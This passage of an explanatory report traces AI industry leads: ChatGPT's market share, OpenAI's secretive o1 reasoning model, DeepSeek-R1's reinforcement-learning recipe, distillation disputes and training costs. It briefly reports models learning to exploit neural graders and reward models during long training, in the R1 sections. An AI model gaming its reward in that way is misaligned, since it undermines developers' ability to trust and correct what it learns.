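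Imitation can therefore transfer real ability if the examples are numerous, include the reasoning steps, or concentrate on one kind of task. The original study was reassuring to leaders worried about competitors for only a few weeks. Imitation still requires a capable starting model, though, and the follower usually can't get far past the model it copies.

### What stayed with OpenAI

Rivals had the method before ChatGPT and comparable products within months, but OpenAI kept most of the audience. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users on 3 June 2026, and Google announced the same for its assistant Gemini, Bard's successor, about ten weeks later. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a report in the newsletter Big Technology, says ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, according to the head of its consumer product.

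How far rivals have eroded this position depends heavily on what one counts:

- Visits to AI websites, October 2026: ChatGPT had 55.7%, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, by the web-analytics firm Similarweb's figures, which 林 (2026) reports in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* ("Gemini passes a billion, but its traffic is still less than half its rival's").
- Share of the market for assistant apps, end of May 2026: ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Hale (2026) covered the result in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*.
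- Website and app sessions across six chatbots, September 2026: ChatGPT had more than 81%, by an estimate from the company Graphite in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

One likely reason for the spread is that counting sessions gives more weight to habitual users. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month is one monthly user of each, but nearly all their sessions are with ChatGPT. Google's figures are also hard to compare with other companies'. Similarweb leaves out phone apps, through which many people reach Gemini, and Gemini's billion users do not include people who use AI inside Google's search engine, Gmail or Docs.

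The trend in each assistant's share of use is clearer than the exact level. In the year to October 2026, Gemini's share of website visits rose from 13.6% to 24.2% and Claude's from 2.3% to 11.5%, a combined gain of almost 20 points. But Gemini's share had reached about 27.8% in May before falling, and ChatGPT's has recovered slightly since April. Four years after its launch, ChatGPT is still the most used assistant by all these counts, though its lead has narrowed a good deal.

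Brand and habit probably explain much of this persistence. "ChatGPT" became many people's word for an AI assistant, and satisfied users have little reason to switch to one that is only slightly better. Unlike a start-up with an equally good model, Google could overcome some of this by adding Gemini to Android, Chrome and its search engine, which billions of people already used.

Claude's 11.5% of visits is a poor guide to Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. OpenAI began selling a $20-a-month subscription in February 2023, but most users pay nothing. Businesses also pay to build models into their own software, and neither website visits nor app sessions include that use.

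A commercial lead matters for local takeoff mainly if it can fund a technical lead. Users bring in revenue and attract investors, the money pays for chips and researchers, and better models keep the users. This is the cumulative advantage that Hanson listed in 2008. It has helped OpenAI only to a limited extent, because Google can pay for chips with its advertising income and Anthropic could raise money from investors without first having a popular consumer product.

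A large audience also helps competitors. ChatGPT's users posted so many of their conversations online that Gudibande and colleagues could assemble their broad training set without sending any queries to OpenAI. A company could prevent this by not releasing its assistant, but it would then give up the users and the revenue they bring.

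## OpenAI's o1 and the private lead before its release, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT took about as long to answer a hard question as an easy one. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before answering. OpenAI published the model's scores but kept the training method secret, and it had kept the idea secret for most of the previous year. Of the five advances, o1 is therefore the best evidence of how well secrecy works.

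### Training on long chains of reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so it can do more on a difficult problem if it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, and an OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 79%. But models that had only learned to imitate text tended to continue from a mistake as if it were correct.

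Reinforcement learning can change that. Chat assistants had learned from a network that predicted people's preferences, but in mathematics and programming a simple program can often check whether an answer is right. OpenAI has not published its procedure for o1. The basic version of the technique works like this:

1. The model writes many chains of reasoning for a problem, each ending in an answer.
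2. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each chain with the right answer and 0 to the others.
3. The training algorithm makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely.

For each chain, the simplest algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to (r − b) times the gradient of log p, where r is the chain's reward, b is the average reward, and p is the probability the model gave the chain. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the chain more likely.

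Suppose the model makes 100 attempts and checks its work in only 10 of them. Six of those 10 succeed, compared with 18 of the other 90. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.24. Subtracting that average gives each success a weight of 0.76 and each failure a weight of −0.24. The attempts with a check have a total weight of 6 × 0.76 − 4 × 0.24 = 3.6, and the attempts without one have a total of −3.6. After the update, the model will therefore check its work more often, although nobody showed it how or asked it to.

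Three of o1's developers described something similar in October 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said the team had long discussed how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. As a baseline they let it think for longer, and it began doing both without further help. Lightman had spent most of two and a half years trying to make language models better at mathematics. He became convinced when a model trained this way beat all the team's specialised systems and, when stuck, wrote that it had gone wrong and should step back.

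Most of the ideas behind o1 were public. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. A model with 6 billion parameters trained this way did nearly as well on common-sense questions as a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. In May 2023 Lightman and others at OpenAI published a study of process supervision, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong instead of judging only the final answer. They also released the 800,000 marks they had collected. Brown said many researchers had lost faith in reinforcement learning after GPT-3 did so well without it, which may help explain why no rival had pushed these ideas as far.

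### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

The scores in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compare o1 with GPT-4o, the company's best general model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
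| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge), one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

Elsewhere in the same post OpenAI gives GPT-4o 12% on the AIME, but the gap is very large with either figure. The public could use only the preview in September, and the full o1 followed in December. The gains were uneven. On MMLU, which tests knowledge more than calculation, o1 improved little on GPT-4o and scored slightly lower than its own preview. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview's answers in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not in some kinds of writing.

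OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ C,

where C is compute and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, until the score nears 100%. The scaling laws of 2020 had told developers what they could get for a larger training run. Now they could also spend more on a single hard question. One way to do so is to make many attempts. The full o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scorer chose among 1,000. So 64 times the compute bought 9 points, and 1,000 times bought 19.

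The charts had no figures on their compute axes, so competitors could see the trend but not how much compute was needed. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, the problems it was trained on and the details of the algorithm. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI cited user experience, "competitive advantage", and a wish to monitor the model's reasoning without training it to look acceptable. Microsoft had already shown with Orca how much an imitator could gain from answers that included the reasoning, so hiding the chains denied rivals the best material for distillation.

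### Nine times the compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much larger GPT-4o's original training run would have had to be to match o1. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, plotted against their training compute, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, so nearly all of the gain came from the method.

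Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that training compute for leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate a ninefold increase takes around 19 months. The wait would have been shorter in practice, because developers find other improvements in the meantime.

The estimate has serious weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI points out. The curve rests on few models, some of which may have seen the test questions in training, and outsiders can't be sure that o1 started from GPT-4o. The estimate also leaves out the price of each answer. When the researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found a gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Training and longer answers contributed about equally, but the longer answers used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which customers had to pay for with every question.

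The size of the gain also depends on the test. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on about nine in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, but were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Those tasks may be harder to reward automatically. Epoch AI thinks the gain from reasoning is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on the benchmarks it measured.

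### A faster trend after o1

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more benchmarks and more developers. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI drew one trend line through the reasoning models that set a record at release and another through the earlier record-setters without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier models.

Both lines cover September 2024, when the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The method that AI Impacts used for AlexNet gives a similar answer. The best score before o1 was 130.0, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview, scored 136.6. At 6 points a year, that 6.6-point rise should have taken 13 months, but it took under three, so o1-mini was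 about ten months early. Uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone widens that estimate to between three and thirteen months. The jump was about the size of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 and much smaller than AlexNet's three years, though each figure measures something different.

The change in slope may matter more than the jump. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the old line would have reached about 143. The initial jump accounts for only a quarter of that gap. As with AlexNet, most of the effect came from later progress, in this case by several companies. This was partly because developers had only begun to spend on this kind of training. OpenAI's successor to o1, o3, used roughly ten times as much of it.

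It is harder to know how much of the acceleration came from o1's method. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so comparing reasoning models with others is partly a comparison of two periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. Three of the study's four measures showed an acceleration, but all three lean towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Two lines with a jump between them predicted new results best overall, but some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is uncertain whether there was a sudden break at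 all.

The timing is also a problem. An earlier fit, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem and adds that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. With so few record-setting models, a fitted date could easily be off by several months. The later non-reasoning models are also a flawed comparison, because some learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1. The safest conclusion is that o1's method caused a large improvement in mathematics and programming, and probably a good part of the general acceleration.

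### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience on 16 November 2023, the day before the board dismissed him, that he had recently been in the room as the company pushed back "the veil of ignorance". Eight months later, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) mentioned the remark and noted that no reasoning product had appeared.

A week after Altman spoke, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Fortune (2023) added that OpenAI had acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email, and that the system could reportedly do well on basic mathematics tests. The letter is more doubtful than the project. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received it, according to The Decoder's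 *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

Later reports connect Q* to o1. In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* described an internal document its reporters had seen in May. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and that researchers hoped to launch it that autumn. OpenAI's researchers later confirmed that Strawberry had been o1's code name.

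OpenAI therefore had a promising prototype at least ten months before the release, though that does not mean it had o1. A system that passes basic mathematics tests is much weaker than one that solves three-quarters of the AIME, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that even a simple idea takes a lot of work to scale up. Lightman said that new colleagues from universities were often surprised by how much of the job was engineering. The reasoning team eventually grew from a dozen people to more than 300, according to Ashvin Nair, a former member, in Latent Space's interview *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025).

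OpenAI's private lead in the method was probably about a year, since the first rival previews came out in November 2024. That is similar to the 14 months estimated for GPT-3. Its lead in finished systems was shorter. Nobody outside the company knows when o1-preview was ready, but if that was between May and August 2024, and rivals had something comparable between November and January, the lead was three to eight months. Neither figure includes the "years of research" that Brown mentioned, because much of that work failed and an idea gives a company no lead until it works.

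### What the release gave away

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says a source he considers credible told him that OpenAI had held the advance for some time. The source also said that OpenAI's staff believed other leading developers had worked out something similar. In fact the others were well behind, so the release helped them much more than OpenAI had expected. Greenblatt also concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well, given how much the press had already reported.

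This is weak evidence by itself, because it is second-hand testimony from one unnamed person, with no dates or documents, about what a large group believed. But Brown, a named insider, supports part of it. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 podcast interview, he described a colleague who left for a competing laboratory after the discovery but before the announcement. The colleague later told him that the Strawberry models had not seemed like such a big deal at the time. So the competitor had hired someone who knew about the project but still might not have learned that it was worth copying.

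Jesse Hoogland, another AI safety researcher, argued in late 2024 that OpenAI had disclosed enough for others to catch up. The company had said that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought, that the training needed little data, and that the model had learned to correct itself without being explicitly programmed to. Hoogland's argument was that only a few ingredients fit that description, and that they could be combined in a limited number of ways.

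The public guesses of the time support Hoogland only in part. The computer scientist Sasha Rush had narrowed the possibilities to four:

- Guess and check: the model trains on its own successful attempts.
- Process rewards: a second model scores each step.
- Search: the system explores many branches, as AlphaGo did when choosing a move.
- Learning to correct: the model trains on chains that contain a mistake followed by its repair.

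Rush favoured process rewards. Nathan Lambert, who led work on this stage of training at the Allen Institute for AI, at first guessed that o1 combined process rewards and search. He predicted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, just after the release, that an open copy would be harder to make than a copy of ChatGPT. By December he had changed his mind, and he argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that plain reinforcement learning on checkable answers could explain everything, and that OpenAI's publicity had pointed people towards search. His own team had seen a model start to write "wait, let me check that" after long training of this kind.

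The disclosed facts about o1 narrowed the possible methods behind it to a short list, but experts who studied those facts closely still picked the wrong one or changed their minds. This uncertainty mattered less than it might have, because a laboratory with enough compute could try each method, and the simplest was sufficient, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025. OpenAI has never confirmed that it used the same method.

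Greenblatt thought rivals learned more from using the model than from OpenAI's announcement, and that before the release they had not been sure the work was important enough to copy. Similarly, with GPT-3, a public result persuaded DeepMind and Google to commit money to an idea they already knew. Rumours of Q* had contained much of the same information about o1, but rivals could not check them by testing the model on a mathematics exam.

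If that is right, OpenAI largely chose when its private lead would end. Had it waited, rivals might have taken considerably longer to catch up, although the published work on STaR and process supervision makes a delay of many years unlikely. OpenAI also had a financial reason not to wait. Woo and colleagues reported that it was trying to launch Strawberry while seeking more capital, and a company raising money has good reason to show its best work.

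## DeepSeek-R1 and the other reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's private lead ended within ten weeks of o1-preview's release, when DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, put its own reasoning model online. Two months later, DeepSeek published the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and explained how it had trained it. The common summary that DeepSeek matched o1 in four months is true of only one of the two versions of o1. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had matched o1 partly by copying.

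| Released | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Private |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Public |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Private |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Public |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 130 | Private |
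| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | Private |

The first three models were previews or experimental versions, but so was the OpenAI model they followed. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, 46 days before R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a language model it had just trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times as much as GPT-3.

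The first reasoning model built on it, R1-Zero, was an experiment in training a model to reason without human examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model received a question and an instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. It made 16 attempts at each question. A program checked them against known answers or, for code, test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. Attempts also earned a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The team did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit such graders during long training.

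The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes in the parameters is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that February, seven months before o1-preview. For each attempt it computes a weight, A:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward and the group is all the attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

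- The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25.
- The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.
- Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73.
- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

Training then makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight had been right, its weight would have been +2.65, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one does. If all eight had been wrong, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can change the model and, like the training of chat assistants, penalises drift from an earlier version.

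PPO, the standard algorithm for training chat assistants, trains a second network to predict the reward and measures each attempt against that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model, so GRPO saves a lot of memory and computation by using the group's average reward instead. GRPO was more a convenience than a necessity, since PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning when DeepSeek compared the two on a smaller model.

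R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare until about step 8,000 and then surged, which the team called an "aha moment" in the model's development. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both scores and answer lengths jumped, so the longer limit probably caused at least some of the sudden change.

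R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese, and the model handled ordinary requests poorly. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from V3-Base in four further stages. The table gives the model's score after each stage on the AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
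| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| 1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The solutions for the first stage came from R1-Zero. The team kept correct, legible ones, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and used DeepSeek's chat model, V3, to rewrite more in that style. For the third stage, the model from stage two produced about 600,000 correct solutions, and DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. In the last stage, reward models judged helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained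 with them for longer.

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME. The four training stages mostly made the model easier to use, much as human feedback had done for GPT-3 without teaching it much.

DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate methods, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the team's report, lists as failures. One rewarded each step of a solution, but steps were hard to define and to check. The other was a tree search like AlphaGo's, which struggled because text can branch in far more ways than a board game. Both methods had been among the leading public guesses about how o1 worked.

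### Which o1 DeepSeek matched

The ECI scores below are Epoch AI's. The other scores for o1-preview come from OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek reported the rest, taking o1's from OpenAI because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

| Test | o1-preview | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 44.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
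| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | 92.3% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| ECI | 135.8 | 139.7 | 142.7 |

"Matched in four months" is accurate for o1-preview. R1 came out 130 days later and was far better at mathematics and competitive programming, though the two companies used different sets of programming contests. R1 was slightly worse at graduate-level science and general knowledge, and nearly 4 points ahead on the ECI. In mathematics alone, a rival matched o1-preview sooner. QwQ, released 77 days after o1-preview, scored higher than it on the AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, with 50.0%. But QwQ scored only 54.5% on the graduate-level science questions, almost 19 points below o1-preview.

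R1 equalled the full o1 on the AIME and slightly beat it on two other tests of mathematics and programming. It trailed on the science questions and on a test of editing existing code (53.3% to 61.7%), and was furthest behind on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). On the ECI it was 3 points behind, which is about two and a half months of progress at the reasoning models' rate. R1 therefore did not match the full o1 on every test. The popular claim that it caught up in four months compares its scores with the full o1's but counts from the release of the preview. If R1 had matched the full o1, the lag would have been 46 days.

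One could defend the claim by noting that OpenAI had published scores for an unreleased version of the full o1 in September, including 74.4% on the AIME, and that R1 beat that score 130 days later. Even this defense holds only for mathematics and programming, because R1 scored below the unreleased version's 77.3% in science.

The AIME comparison has another weakness. The 2024 competition took place before V3-Base's July 2024 knowledge cutoff, so the training text may have included discussions of its problems. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten consecutive words with a test question, but acknowledged that this would not catch paraphrases. The 2025 competition is a cleaner test because its problems appeared after the training. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%, so the two models were close at mathematics, though perhaps not quite as close as the 2024 scores suggest.

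Users also rated R1 close to o1. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model four days after its release, in the ranking that adjusts for style.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. DeepSeek was therefore still behind OpenAI, although it had caught up with o1-preview and come close to o1.

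### Discovery, imitation or distillation

DeepSeek might have found the method independently, learned from o1's release that it was worth pursuing, or trained its models on OpenAI's outputs. All three can be partly true, and the evidence for each concerns a different part of the work.

The date of GRPO supports the case for independent discovery. By February 2024 DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning to improve a small model at mathematics, and one of its researchers, Junxiao Song, had proposed GRPO and introduced automatic checking of answers. Sixty-nine days would also have been very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing. DeepSeek probably already had the software, problems and people it needed when o1-preview appeared.

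The team later tested whether the method depended on training on other models' reasoning. It took Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024 that could not have been trained on output from o1, and gave it about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason better without any examples from o1. The score was still far below R1's 79.8%, and the test can't separate how much of that gap came from V3-Base's size and how much from its training data.

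The timing of the reasoning-model releases suggests a common cause rather than independent discovery. OpenAI had the method for most of a year while no competitor showed anything like it. Then five companies released reasoning models within 165 days of o1-preview, two of them on the same day.

One possible cause is that language models had only just become good enough for the method to work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for Nature, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that a model has to be a fairly good guesser to begin with, because if every attempt at a problem fails, it gets no reward and learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds 15.6% of the time, V3-Base's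 average on the AIME, the chance is 93%. DeepSeek ran into this problem in its early experiments, where models with 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no real improvement on the AIME. The method began to work well only at 32 billion and above.

That may be part of the reason DeepSeek did not have a reasoning model earlier, but it is a poor explanation for Google and Anthropic, which had strong base models well before September 2024. OpenAI's release of o1 showed all five companies the result at the same time, and this is the best explanation of why they moved when they did. DeepSeek's earlier work explains how it could move so fast.

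OpenAI favoured the third explanation. In January 2025 the press reported that its researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. When Nature published the peer-reviewed paper that September, it also released the team's exchanges with the referees. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek said in those exchanges that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. It acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. According to the longer report, the web data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", which DeepSeek said it had not included on purpose.

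The dates support DeepSeek's denial. If V3-Base's web text ends in July 2024, it could include answers from GPT-4 but nothing from o1, which came out later. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so an imitator could have collected only its answers and summaries. But the denial doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models. Their step-by-step answers would have made V3-Base more likely to guess right, which reinforcement learning depends on, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

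Two researchers who commented on the published paper mostly accepted DeepSeek's account. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Such replications are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1, but they can't establish whether it did. The company has published only samples of its training data.

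The suspicion was reasonable, because copying a reasoning model works extremely well. DeepSeek measured this with Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba model, training one copy by reinforcement learning and fine-tuning another on R1's 800,000 examples:

| Model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba's own reasoning model) | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
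| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to Alibaba's model, the result nearly equalled Alibaba's own reasoning model. Distilling R1 into the same Alibaba model, by training it on examples R1 had written, beat both by more than 20 points on the AIME. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score, though it was much weaker than GPT-4o at science. Unlike the examples used for broad imitations of ChatGPT in 2023, R1's examples transferred real skill, at least at mathematics and programming, because they included the full reasoning and DeepSeek had filtered out the wrong answers.

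DeepSeek therefore released what OpenAI had tried hardest to protect. Anyone could download R1, read its reasoning in full and train other models on it. By September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, and Sun thought that nearly all that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on it in some way. It took just over four months for an open-weight model to beat o1-preview, compared with 23 months for the first open-weight replication of GPT-3.

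The dispute over distillation continued into 2026 with new accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
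| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts reportedly gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. This gives an imitator a plausible chain of thought even when the original is hidden. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other records, in some cases to particular researchers. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

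These accusations are weak evidence about R1. Anthropic did not date the campaigns or connect them to that model, and Claude had no reasoning mode until a month after R1 came out. DeepSeek's alleged total of exchanges was the smallest of the three, less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to fine-tune R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a substantial training set for any company. Anthropic competes with all three developers and used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to emphasise how much they depend on American models. Its evidence is largely account records that outsiders can't examine.

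Distillation from OpenAI's models was probably a minor factor in R1, and happened mainly through OpenAI outputs in the web text used for training. It may have mattered much more for some later models. If DeepSeek had been trying to match a project kept completely secret, it would have had only its own research on mathematics to work from.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek estimated that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rented for $2 an hour. The United States allowed companies to sell the H800 to China until 2023.

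| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The figure is plausible but easy to misread. It excludes the roughly $6 million spent on V3-Base, so it covers only about a twentieth of the combined cost of the two final runs. It also excludes salaries, trials on smaller models, failed experiments with step-by-step rewards and tree search, and the purchase of the chips. The press reported at the time that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, though the R1 run used only 512 chips.

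Those 512 chips took a little over eight days to train R1-Zero and just over three to train R1. For a company that already had a good base model, the final runs for a reasoning model took less than two weeks, so most of the 130 days must have gone to other work, such as preparing problems, making the software stable and working out which method to use.

R1's low price helped set off a fall of about 17% in Nvidia's share price, since investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued within days that they had misunderstood it. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, took V3 to be the more impressive piece of engineering and said that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He then argued that even V3's cost was about what one should have expected:

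1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about four each year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, so a model equally good should by now cost a third or a quarter as much.
3. V3 was somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by an amount worth about another factor of two.
4. A price about eight times lower would therefore have been normal.

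Amodei would not give an exact cost for his own model. If it was $30 million, the trend implies a cost of a little under $4 million for V3, less than DeepSeek's $6 million. On these numbers, V3 was good work at an ordinary price, and it was news because a Chinese company was the first to show the expected drop in cost.

The argument depends heavily on its first step, which Amodei called a guess. His team at OpenAI had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year, not counting improvements in hardware. At that rate, the cost would be expected to fall by a factor of about 3.4 instead of eight, to nearly $9 million, and V3 would have cost well under the prediction. Amodei thought progress had sped up a lot since 2020, which is likely, but V3's cost could still fall on either side of the trend. He also had a stake in the answer because he ran a competitor and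 supported export controls. His more general point does not depend on the exact rate. DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly smaller than that of the American laboratories, and the difference looks enormous only when the cost of one final run is compared with another company's whole budget.

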